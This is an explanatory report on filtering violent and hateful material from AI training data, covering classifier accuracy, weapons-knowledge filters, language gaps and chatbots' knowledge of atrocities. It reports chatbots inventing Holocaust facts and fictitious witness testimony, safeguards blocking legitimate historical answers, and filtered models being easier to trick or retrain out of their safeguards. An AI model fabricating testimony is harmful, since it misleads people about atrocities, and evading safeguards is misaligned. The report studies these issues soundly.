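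Stranisci and Hardmeier think developers lost interest in filtering as they turned to safety measures applied after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 article by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, also points to commercial reasons for developers' silence about filtering, namely competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

Even when developers name a filter, outsiders may not be able to examine it. DeepMind filtered the data for its Gopher model with Google's SafeSearch, a proprietary system that mainly targets pornography, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). Despite its name, SafeSearch probably did not remove the violence from Gopher's data.

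OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is unusually specific in listing violence and hateful content among the material the company filtered from the training data. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) refers more generally to harmful or sensitive content and gives sexual material involving minors as its example. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 (2025) mentions safety filtering without defining it, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) mentions classification as one of the company's filtering methods. A historian could not determine from any of these descriptions whether the developer had kept the judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal.

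EleutherAI found in 2025 that no model provider had described its safety filtering methods, how much data it removed or precisely how the removal affected the model's abilities. Independent researchers therefore have to study published filters. The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues used four, the newest from 2024, so its results may not apply to the filters behind today's strongest models.

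### Image and video models

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of its filters for DALL-E 2, an image generator it released in 2022. *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) explains how the company removed graphic violence and sexual images from the training data. Staff wrote a description of each category and labelled a few hundred images by hand. They trained a classifier on these images, used it to find others it was likely to misclassify, then labelled those and retrained it.

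OpenAI deliberately set the filters to remove too much, reasoning that developers can add missing images later more easily than they can make a model forget something. That is a good argument for a product that makes pictures on request, but it means the filters wrongly remove more acceptable images, including photographs of war. Such a filter could easily catch Nick Ut's photograph of Kim Phuc, which Facebook once removed as child nudity. OpenAI didn't report how many news or historical photographs the filters removed.

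OpenAI did find that filtering made the word "woman" 14 percent less frequent in the image captions, but "man" only 6 percent less frequent. One likely reason is that the sexual images in the original data showed more women. OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Developers could use the same method to compensate for lost war photographs, but only if enough similar pictures survived the filter.

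OpenAI later extended these methods to video. Its *Sora System Card* (2024) says the company removed the most explicit, violent or otherwise sensitive material, including some hate symbols. If those symbols include the swastika, a filter that ignores context could remove newsreels from Nazi Germany.

The loss matters more for a model that helps investigators find executions in footage than for an image generator, whose pictures aren't records of real events. A developer who builds such a detector from a heavily filtered model may have to add real examples back.

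### Narrower filters for weapons knowledge

Since 2025, AI developers have published more about filters that target dangerous technical knowledge. Anthropic's filter is designed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tests six ways of detecting such material, from matching the names of dangerous substances to prompting a large language model to apply written rules.

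The researchers tested most of the methods on documents that versions of the same large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written for the purpose. The large model with written rules did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Running the large model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers chose a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

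They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and gave both a multiple-choice test on weapons knowledge. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The unfiltered model scored 33.7 percent and the filtered one 30.8 percent. Measured from the level of guessing, the loss is:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33 percent

Scores for general knowledge, prose and code didn't fall significantly. But the unfiltered model already scored poorly on weapons questions, so the 33 percent reduction amounts to fewer than three extra wrong answers per 100 questions.

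When Chen and colleagues added the large model as a second step, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the invented documents on which the large model had excelled. A violence filter tested only on invented atrocity reports could fail on real pages for the same reason.

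The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which EleutherAI developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, covers only biological risks. It first checks each document for about 6,000 technical terms. The roughly 90 percent of documents that contain fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. In the two-stage version, a classifier then examines the rest. Because most documents never reach the classifier, filtering more than 400 million documents added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

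The best versions of the filter brought the model's score on a biological risk test close to that of random guessing without a notable loss of unrelated knowledge. The effect partly survived when the researchers tried to undo it by training the model on 300 million tokens from papers on biological risks, after which it still did worse on the test than the unfiltered model. The filtered model did much better when the prompt included the relevant information, so the filter had removed the knowledge but not the model's ability to use it.

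This design is much less likely than C4's rule to remove long documents. A single term isn't enough to remove a page, and in the two-stage version two terms aren't enough either. If a developer used it to filter violent material, a tribunal's judgment containing the word "rape" would go to a classifier instead of being deleted.

Histories of Srebrenica or the Rwandan genocide should pass through almost untouched, because neither filter targets violence in general. The filters are more likely to remove histories of the weapons themselves. An inspectors' report on a sarin attack in Syria may name the chemical, its ingredients and the traces it leaves in blood. A study of Unit 731, the Japanese army unit that killed prisoners in germ warfare experiments, may name many diseases and ways of spreading them. Simple term matching could remove both, and even a good classifier might misclassify passages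 that explain how a weapon worked. Losing a few thousand such documents would barely change scores on the general knowledge tests, and neither publication gives separate results for this kind of history.

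## Can a classifier tell a record of violence from its promotion?

A classifier can only partly tell a record of violence from its promotion. Recent language models can distinguish many reports of violence from the threats and slurs they quote. But the best-documented filter built to remove the promotion of violence while keeping discussion of it misses more than half of the promotion, and most of the pages it wrongly flags only report what happened.

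### The same words, used and mentioned

Suppose a militia commander posts the words "burn the village". A survivor later writes that he shouted "burn the village" and that his men then killed her brothers. A reporter quotes her, and a prosecutor copies the quotation into an indictment. All four texts contain the order, but the survivor's also describes the killings, so software that counted violent words would rate her testimony as worse than the commander's post.

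Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. The commander uses the words to give an order, while the other three mention them to report what he said. A survivor who repeats a slur when describing an attack is also mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that journalism, legal disclosures and personal testimony rely on mentioning harmful language.

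Gligorić and colleagues tested this problem with replies that people had written to challenge hateful posts. They asked GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it. It misclassified 20 percent of the mentions as uses. When they asked whether each text was hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9 percent of the replies, and Google's Perspective classifier wrongly flagged 20 percent. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12 percent of replies to hatred of Jews but less than 1 percent of replies to hatred of migrants, which suggests that it might also wrongly flag histories of antisemitism.

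Two of their results from a similar test on false claims suggest that careful records are especially likely to be wrongly flagged. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25 percent of the replies that contained quotation marks, compared with 10 percent of the rest. It also made fewer mistakes when the writer objected strongly, with words such as "lies" or "misleading". Judges on a tribunal quote threats exactly and seldom denounce them, so their judgments could be wrongly flagged for both reasons.

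When the researchers explained the difference between use and mention to GPT-4, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step, its false alarm rate on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9 percent to 1.6 percent. The share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80 to 78 percent.

For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians write online. Both sentences in a pair contain the same slur, but only one counts as misogyny. The best of five simple classifiers got both sentences right in 82 percent of these pairs, and a leading language model got every pair right. However, a filter that matched these labels perfectly could still remove testimony. In the paper's running example, "She was called [SLUR]" counts as misogyny, while a sentence saying it is wrong to call a woman [SLUR]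 does not. A witness statement would often look like the first sentence.

### Safe, topical and toxic

Many moderation tools have only two labels, safe and toxic, and a history of a massacre fits neither well. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) adds a third label, topical, for pages that discuss a harm without promoting it, and uses safe for pages that have nothing to do with the harm. One of its examples of a topical page is Britannica's history of riots and protests in the United States.

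The researchers, who work at Microsoft, apply the labels separately to five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm. A page can therefore be topical for one harm and toxic for another.

To build a test set, the researchers drew a million random pages from Common Crawl and used GPT-4o to pick out the roughly 50,000 with even a remote connection to one of the harms. They chose 491 pages to cover all five harms, including some unrelated pages for variety. Two specialists with more than five years' experience each labelled every page independently, then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For hate and violence, the set has 59 topical pages and 43 toxic ones, so one toxic page changes recall by more than two percentage points.

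Mendu and colleagues then wrote a long prompt for GPT-4o with instructions and worked examples for applying the labels. GPT-4o is expensive to run on billions of pages, so they used its labels to train a much smaller model, HarmFormer. GPT-4o labelled 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer English corpus also built from Common Crawl. The researchers trained HarmFormer on about 253,000 of these pages and tested it on about 14,000 others.

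| Labeller | Tested against | Toxic pages for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the prompt | Specialists' labels | All harms | 87% | 79% |
| GPT-4o with the prompt | Specialists' labels | Hate and violence | 73% | 61% |
| HarmFormer | GPT-4o's labels | All harms | 88% | 81% |
| HarmFormer | GPT-4o's labels | Sexual content | 92% | 88% |
| HarmFormer | GPT-4o's labels | Hate and violence | 59% | 44% |

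HarmFormer's overall score looks good largely because the model detects sexual content and self-harm well. A developer who saw only that score might not realise that the model misses 56 percent of pages promoting hate or violence.

Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were on what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages, which describe an incident, or repeat what one person or group said about another, without justifying it. GPT-4o, whose labels HarmFormer learned from, also mistook these pages for harmful ones. The errors are therefore concentrated on news stories and similar accounts, where they do the most damage to the historical record.

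Long documents add to the problem because HarmFormer reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 750 words, and a tribunal's judgment can be more than a hundred times as long. A developer would have to classify the judgment by its opening or split it into pieces. A piece might contain a militia leader's speech but not the sentence that says who gave it and why the court quoted it, so the quotation would look like promotion of violence.

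How the developer combines the scores for a page's pieces also affects whether the page is filtered out. To test Perspective on the same 491 pages, the researchers cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and kept the highest score. This way, one quoted threat can get a whole report filtered out, much as a single listed word does under C4's blocklist.

### How much violence do web corpora contain?

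Mendu and colleagues also used GPT-4o's labels on the 3 million pages to estimate how common each kind of page is.

| Corpus | Toxic for hate and violence | Topical for hate and violence | Toxic for any harm | Topical for any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

These figures are evidence against the strongest fears about filtering. Topical pages on hate and violence make up more than twice as large a share of C4 as of the raw crawl, even though C4's blocklist removed every page containing the word "rape". The share in FineWeb is larger still. This is probably because quality filters remove many of the shopping sites in the raw crawl, which leaves news, law and health pages as a larger part of the corpus.

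C4's filters may have removed records of violence even though the topical share rises from 1.2 percent in the raw crawl to 2.8 percent in C4. If the filters kept fewer than 43 percent of the pages they started with, C4 has fewer topical pages than its source. The shares also can't show which accounts remain, because a local crime report and a survivor's account of genocide each count as one topical page.

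C4's blocklist seems to have done damage in one category, sexual content. This is the only harm for which C4's topical share is no higher than the raw crawl's (0.5 percent in both, compared with 1.4 percent in FineWeb). Most words on the list are sexual, so this result is expected. Many of the missing pages were probably about sexual health or relationships, but some may have been records of sexual violence.

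### Filtering a million pages

At FineWeb's rates, a million pages include 3,000 that are toxic for hate and violence and 35,000 that are topical. The simplest way to remove the toxic pages is to remove everything on the subject. That costs the developer nearly 12 topical pages for each toxic one:

35,000 / 3,000 = 11.7

HarmFormer is much more selective. At its reported recall of 44 percent and precision of 59 percent, the numbers are:

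Toxic pages caught = 3,000 × 0.44 = 1,320

All pages flagged = 1,320 / 0.59 = 2,237

Pages wrongly flagged = 2,237 − 1,320 = 917

| Filter | Toxic pages removed | Toxic pages left | Other pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Ban on the subject | 3,000 | 0 | 35,000 |
| HarmFormer | 1,320 | 1,680 | 917 |

Even if all 917 wrongly flagged pages were topical, the developer would lose only 2.6 percent of the topical pages. HarmFormer would therefore preserve far more of the historical record than a ban on the subject would, but it leaves more toxic pages in the corpus than it removes.

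HarmFormer's precision could easily be lower on a real corpus. The researchers left out most of the safe pages when they chose data for training and testing, so that the labels would be better balanced. This is a sensible way to train a classifier, but it leaves fewer safe pages in the test for the model to wrongly flag. In the example, 962,000 pages are neither toxic nor topical for hate and violence. If HarmFormer wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of these, it would add 962 false alarms to the existing 917, and its precision would fall from 59 to 41 percent.

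The test is also less reliable because GPT-4o supplied the labels. On the specialists' set, GPT-4o missed 39 percent of the pages that were toxic for hate and violence. If HarmFormer correctly flags a page that GPT-4o missed, the test counts it as a false alarm. HarmFormer may therefore be better than its score in some cases, but it may also have learned GPT-4o's mistakes. The figures of 3,000 and 35,000 in the example are estimates because they also come from GPT-4o's labels.

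### Stronger models with a written policy

A developer can now give a language model a full written policy like those platforms give their moderators. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) divides such policies into the content they regulate, the context that affects a decision, the exceptions, and the action that follows. A typical rule bans content depicting sexual violence but allows posts that condemn it or raise awareness of it. A model that understands the policy might be able to apply that exception, which a blocklist can't do.

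*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,000 posts from the social media platform Bluesky. Under its policy, Bluesky welcomes journalism, education and survivors' stories if they carry the right labels. The researchers labelled every post by hand, then gave several models different amounts of the policy. Models that received only short definitions flagged far too many posts. Adding the reasons for the rules and details on how to apply them roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, by up to 25 percent.

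| Model with the full policy | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | Precision, posts Bluesky had already labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% | 67% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 31% | 58% | 87% |

Both tests used the same models and policy, but the mix of posts was very different. The researchers judged 2.7 percent of the random posts to be unsafe, compared with 84 percent of the posts Bluesky had labelled. When nearly every post is harmful, a model has few chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. Test sets with an unusually large share of harmful pages can make a training data filter look better than it is for the same reason. The random sample had only about 27 unsafe posts, so its figures are rough.

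Majumdar and colleagues also collected 1,000 harmless posts from news organisations, governments, charities and academic and scientific bodies. With the full policy, neither Gemini nor GPT flagged any of them. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect unsafe content, flagged 15 percent under its own rules and 4 percent under Bluesky's. It did worse than the general-purpose model it was built from, so a specialised safety model isn't necessarily a better filter.

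This is encouraging for institutional sources, but it isn't a test on atrocity records. The harmless posts covered all subjects, and probably few of them described a killing. The policy calls for a "graphic" label on a photograph of a dead body even when a journalist posts it. A model can therefore score well without distinguishing a war photographer's pictures from a killer's.

Some cases have no agreed answer. When two of the models classified a post differently, two researchers independently judged which classification was better. Their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the disputes were over whether a post was merely rude, but people also disagree about when angry testimony becomes a call for revenge.

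Computing power is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Gemma 4, an open model that did nearly as well as Gemini, processed about 49 posts a minute on one Nvidia H200 chip, images included. At that speed, 1,000 chips could check the 395 million pages of C4's unblocked version in less than six days. Web pages are usually longer than posts, so the check might take several times longer, but a first filter that needs little computing power could set aside most pages that have nothing to do with violence.

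### Languages of recent conflicts

HarmFormer's test covered only English, but much of the testimony from recent wars is in Arabic, Burmese, Ukrainian and other languages. Classifiers tend to do worse in languages with fewer labelled examples, and good scores on specially written tests can hide the size of this gap.

For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had people label 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. The sample covered eight languages, including Arabic, and four English-speaking countries. The researchers scored each classifier by average precision, which combines precision across all levels of recall. The mean score was 87 percent on short sentences written as tests, 40 percent on existing research datasets and 9 percent on the tweets. In Arabic, Perspective scored 90 percent on the test sentences and 10 percent on the tweets, and no other classifier did better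 on the tweets.

Hate speech made up less than 1 percent of the tweets on average, which explains some of the fall. Another cause was that the classifiers confused mentioning hateful language with using it. In one false alarm, a user had asked whether a political scientist called Ukrainians "subhumans". The general language models in this test were small ones from 2024, so today's best models would probably do better.

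Dialects make Arabic even harder to classify. According to *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025), many Arabic datasets cover only formal Arabic or one dialect, which limits how well classifiers trained on them work on other varieties. A filter trained on Egyptian tweets could misclassify the testimony of a witness from Darfur.

The evidence for Ukrainian is more hopeful, though it comes from other kinds of harm. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial safety tool on messages from offenders and victims' accounts of past incidents, covering fraud, bullying and similar harms. The texts were in English, Ukrainian and mixtures such as Surzhyk, which combines Ukrainian and Russian. The tool caught 95 percent of the offenders' messages and flagged none of the 126 accounts from victims.

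So software can sometimes tell a victim's story from an offender's message, even in a language with relatively few resources. But an IT company paid for the study, and language models wrote all the cases. The tool was also less accurate in Ukrainian when Tuzhykov changed harmful messages just enough to make them harmless. It wrongly flagged 7 of the 36 originally written in Ukrainian, compared with 3 of 111 in English. A survivor's statement that repeats most of a threat could be similarly hard to classify.

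No published test appears to measure whether a classifier can separate records of violence from incitement in Burmese. *BURMESE-SAN* (2026) is a general benchmark for language models in Burmese, but a model could do well on it and still confuse a Rohingya witness with the soldier he quotes. The nearest evidence comes from *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including OpenAI's o3 in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The models recognised direct threats and slurs well, but did worst on sentences that quoted or referred to hate speech to condemn it.

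Old and scanned documents, which often need classifiers of their own, are another gap in these tests.

### When the promotion is the record

Some pages, such as the Myanmar army's Facebook posts about the Rohingya, are both a record of violence and a promotion of it. Under Mendu and colleagues' scheme, the posts would be classed as toxic, so a perfect classifier would remove them. A court judgment that quoted the same posts would be classed as topical and kept.

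That may be acceptable if enough of the posts survive as quotations with an explanation. It would be less acceptable to a historian who wanted a model to recognise the army's phrases in posts that no court had quoted. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help this historian, because the toxic label would be correct.

A page that reprints a propaganda leaflet in full under a short introduction is harder to label. The introduction mentions the leaflet to explain it, but the propagandist wrote nearly all the words on the page. If a developer splits the page into pieces, most will contain only propaganda. Attaching the introduction to every piece would supply the missing context, but propagandists can write introductions too. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can use mentions to disguise what they mean, and a page presented as a record of a massacre may have been written to celebrate it.

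## What does a model lose or gain when violent history is filtered out?

Filtering toxic text out of training data makes a language model produce less abuse, but it has also made models worse at recognising abuse. Its effect on what a model knows about atrocities is still unknown, because nobody appears to have trained two otherwise identical models, one with violent history and one without, and tested both on their knowledge of massacres.

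### The case for filtering

Even a small proportion of unsafe training data can make a model more toxic. For *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers trained open models on harmless examples, then repeated the training with a small proportion of unsafe examples mixed in. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 32 percent of the prompts in one toxicity test after the harmless training and 41 percent after the mixed training. The method in *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much each training example contributes to toxic output and suppresses the influence of the worst ones. Combined with later safety training, it produced models 10 to 30 times less toxic than models that had neither.

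Filtering also makes image generators safer, up to a point. According to *No Safe Dose* (2026), removing unsafe pictures from the training data lowered a generator's unsafe output with almost no loss of picture quality. But models trained without any unsafe pictures still produced some. The rate was 9.6 percent with a text encoder designed for safety, and 23.1 percent in a test that used real training images instead of synthetic ones. A generator can apparently assemble a gory scene from parts that are harmless on their own. Further training on only safe pictures raised the unsafe rate in every version tested.

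Filtering might also protect victims' privacy. A model can memorise passages and repeat them word for word, so it could give a stranger a survivor's name along with her account of a rape. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developers of Beam, a recent language model, removed duplicates to reduce memorisation and scrubbed sensitive personal information. Those steps address the problem directly, whereas a violence filter would remove personal details only when they happened to appear in violent text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that highly toxic documents in the Pile, a public corpus, were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely as average to contain personal details, but it found no such link in C4, another public corpus. Scrubbing can also damage the historical record, since a memorial list is of no use without its names.

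The last argument concerns open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Retraining can undo safeguards that a developer added after pretraining, but it can't easily restore knowledge the model never had. When EleutherAI filtered out knowledge about biological weapons, retraining restored only part of it. It is much less clear that filtering works for hatred. EleutherAI points to two studies in which safety-trained models were sometimes easier to trick when toxic and other harmful content had been removed from their pretraining data. It speculates that the difference arises because a model can't improvise the precise facts needed to build a weapon, but doesn't need such facts to insult someone.

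If that is right, filtering removes facts more durably than it removes attitudes. For violent history, developers would want the opposite.

### The case against

The most obvious loss is factual knowledge. A model trained on few accounts of a massacre may give the wrong death toll, attribute the killings to the wrong army or invent a witness. It will also be less useful for countering denial, because the best answer to a claim that a massacre was staged is to give names, dates and court findings.

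UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, has warned that AI tools may have trained on Holocaust denial websites. Toxicity filters can miss politely worded denial, so removing those sites would require fact-checking or a list of deniers.

Filtering makes models worse at spotting the threats and hate speech that moderators and investigators look for, and researchers have measured this loss better than any other.

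### Less toxic output, worse detection

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. To test toxicity filtering, they scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Google's Perspective classifier, removed everything above a chosen threshold and trained a model on the rest. They also tried removing the least toxic documents instead. They gave every model the same extra training for each test, so that differences in the results would come from pretraining.

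The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. On every detection dataset, the best model was trained with the reversed filter. Filtering also affected ordinary question answering, as these results for C4 show. The starting version of C4 had not gone through the blocklist.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in question-answering score |
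|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (reversed filter) | 92% | +1.7% |

The content a filter removes probably matters as well as the amount. Longpre and colleagues caution that the models may have scored lower simply because they were trained on less data, but a quality filter that kept only 73 percent of C4 raised the average score by 1.2 percent.

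Books had the highest toxicity scores of any source in the Pile, but they also scored well for quality. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of the training data, the model's toxic output fell by about 6 percent and its ability to detect toxicity fell by about 1 percent. A strict toxicity filter would probably remove many war memoirs and novels, which contain swearing and cruelty but also some of the fullest accounts of historical violence.

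These experiments are only indirect evidence about violent history. Perspective was trained on online comments that people had rated for insults, obscenity and threats, and none of the questions were specifically about atrocities. The models were also very small by current standards. A larger model might learn to recognise abuse from fewer examples, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Adding abuse on purpose

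In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, one of the two studies that EleutherAI cites, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and deliberately added toxic text. Their reasoning is that a model represents concepts as directions in a mathematical space, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. If the model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may lie close to those for unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity would disturb them too.

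Li and colleagues measure this overlap as entanglement. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, then:

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only 4 dimensions, the average entanglement can't fall below √(8 / 44), or 0.43, and in practice it was about 0.8. A concept that rarely appeared in the training data started out more entangled than the rest, but its entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of it.

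They then tested the idea on Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They trained versions on a fixed amount of C4 text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, which made up as much as 25 percent of the data. They trained each version twice. The table compares the C4-only model with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan data, using prompts from ToxiGen, a test about minority groups. Perspective rated the answers, and higher scores are more toxic.

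| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. The 4chan model was more toxic than the other model when neither was treated, but less toxic every time both were. Weak steering barely affected how the 4chan model handled ordinary text, while strong steering did noticeable damage to both models, and more to the 4chan one. The benefit peaked at about 10 percent, after which the steered models became more toxic again.

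This is a good argument for judging a filter by the finished product rather than the raw model. It is weaker for open models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off the steering and be left with the more toxic version. It is also weak evidence about testimony, because 4chan posts differ from survivors' statements, and 10 percent is far above the estimated 0.3 percent of C4 pages that are toxic for hate and violence. A developer might need forum posts to teach a model to recognise abuse, but needs court judgments and histories to teach it what happened at Srebrenica.

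### Does the same history survive on other pages?

Defenders of filtering can reply that court judgments and histories are plentiful. The Srebrenica massacre appears in encyclopedias, textbooks, news archives and court records, so a model should learn about it even if a filter removes the most graphic pages.

The arithmetic supports them, at first. Suppose a filter removes each page about an event with probability r, and the event appears on n pages. If the filter's decisions are independent, the probability that it removes every page is:

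rⁿ

If a very aggressive filter removes half of all pages about violent history, an event covered on only one page has a 50 percent chance of disappearing from the training data. The chance falls to 12.5 percent for an event with three pages and 0.1 percent for one with ten. The risk that a model can't reliably recall an event is higher, because a fact usually has to appear in the training data more than once. A genocide covered on tens of thousands of pages, however, is safe.

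Longpre and colleagues have some evidence for this from another experiment, in which they removed one source at a time from the Pile. Leaving out academic papers didn't hurt the model's answers to academic questions. They think web pages and books covered the same topics. Leaving out PubMed, a medical database, lowered scores on biomedical questions by nearly 6 percent, evidently because other sources didn't cover the same material. Filtering would therefore probably do less harm to a model's knowledge of a famous genocide, which many sources describe, than to its knowledge of a single village's destruction.

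The formula also assumes that the filter removes each page independently, which isn't true of blocklists. Almost any full account of mass rape uses the word "rape", so C4's blocklist could remove a thousand such pages as easily as one. Extra copies help only when they differ in what triggers the filter. A model could therefore learn the death toll of a well-documented war but little about the sexual violence in it.

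The problem is worse for languages with little text online. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) reports that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large presence. Many victims of Indonesia's anti-communist killings of 1965 and 1966 were Javanese. Histories of the killings exist in English and Indonesian, but there may be only one copy online of a villager's account in Javanese.

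Much testimony isn't online. Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* that major international libraries have typically digitised less than 10 percent of their collections, and archives and museums even less. Copyright also covers most of these holdings. A filter therefore works on a record that is already sparse. A local archive's website may hold the only digital account of a small massacre, and wrongly blocking that address would remove the account from the training data.

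Filtering may remove details even when the basic facts survive. An encyclopedia can record an atrocity's date, perpetrators and death toll, but it seldom includes what a guard said to a prisoner, which a historian may care about more.

### What models get wrong about atrocities

The published errors fit this pattern fairly well. UNESCO's *AI and the Holocaust* (2024) warned that AI could invent facts about the genocide. In one example, ChatGPT described a "Holocaust by drowning", in which the Nazis supposedly drowned Jews in rivers and lakes. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, generated false quotations from witnesses. *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*, published by IHRA, an intergovernmental body for Holocaust remembrance, says that UNESCO linked such inventions to missing data. It also reports that 60 to 80 percent of search engines' top image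 results for the Holocaust showed one place, Auschwitz-Birkenau, so even an enormous amount of material on an event doesn't guarantee a broad picture of it.

The most detailed test is *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026), which put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat in English, Ukrainian and Russian. It compared the 666 answers with a baseline from expert histories. Even the best combinations of chatbot and language fully matched the baseline only about half the time.

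The chatbots did best on general questions about the Holocaust, where about 70 percent of Bard's and ChatGPT's answers in English were correct. They were usually right about Babyn Yar, where the Nazis shot about 33,000 Jews in September 1941, but did worse on the Lviv pogrom and on a massacre in the small town of Liubar. They did worst on atrocities against Ukrainians. Many of the victims' relatives would ask about these in Ukrainian, and ChatGPT got none of the questions fully right in that language.

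More than half of Bard's answers contained fabrications, including testimony from witnesses who never existed. Its answers also included the false claim that Ukrainians had taken part in killing Jews only once, in the Lviv pogrom. This error shows how a gap in knowledge can produce something close to denial without any hateful language for a toxicity filter to catch.

Makhortykh and colleagues collected these answers in September 2023, so the error rates are a very poor guide to the chatbots people use now. They also asked each question only once per chatbot and language, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The gap between famous and obscure events is more likely to have lasted, because newer models still learn mostly from what is online.

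There are few recent measurements. *Same question, different history* (2026) tested eleven current models in twelve languages, but on disputed inventions, not killings. No audit of that size appears to exist for atrocities. In the collection by Lee and colleagues, a team from the University of California, Los Angeles, found that language models often describe well-documented events accurately. The models still left out important details at random, used sanitised language and tended to end on an uplifting lesson.

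No one has traced any of these errors to a harm filter. Makhortykh and colleagues suspect gaps in the training data, as does UNESCO, but those gaps may exist because nobody digitised the source, a language filter discarded it, or it never existed in the language of the question. Other errors may arise after pretraining. Safety training can teach a model to soften its language or add a moral. Safeguards also blocked some of the chatbots' answers outright, which looks like ignorance to the person asking.

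To separate these causes, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in the harm filter and ask each about famous and obscure atrocities in several languages. Anthropic and EleutherAI have already used this kind of paired training to study filters for weapons knowledge.

### Finding weapons in footage

Investigators need models that recognise violence as well as models that can describe it. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) puts Mnemonic's Syrian Archive at 350,000 hours of video, which would take one person 40 years to watch without stopping.

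Mnemonic wanted software to search these videos for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, but it couldn't find enough pictures of them to train a model. VFRAME, a group that builds image recognition tools for human rights work, made computer-generated ones. In a 2022 pilot, its software found more than 1,000 videos showing the RBK-250, a type of cluster bomb, among some 3 million in the archive, according to Ars Electronica's *VFRAME*.

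*Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* (Harvey and LeBrun, 2023) explains how VFRAME built a detector for the 9N235, a small bomb common in the war in Ukraine. Only hundreds of photographs of it were available online, and many were duplicates. The team took about 200 photographs of a real 9N235 that contained no explosive and turned them into an accurate 3D model. They then used software to generate more than 10,000 pictures of it with different lighting, dirt and damage. Detectors trained only on computer graphics can learn the quirks of the graphics, so the team also 3D-printed replicas and photographed them outdoors.

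The detector found 2,076 of the 2,099 bombs in the test pictures and raised 63 false alarms:

Precision = 2,076 / (2,076 + 63) = 97 percent

Recall = 2,076 / 2,099 = 99 percent

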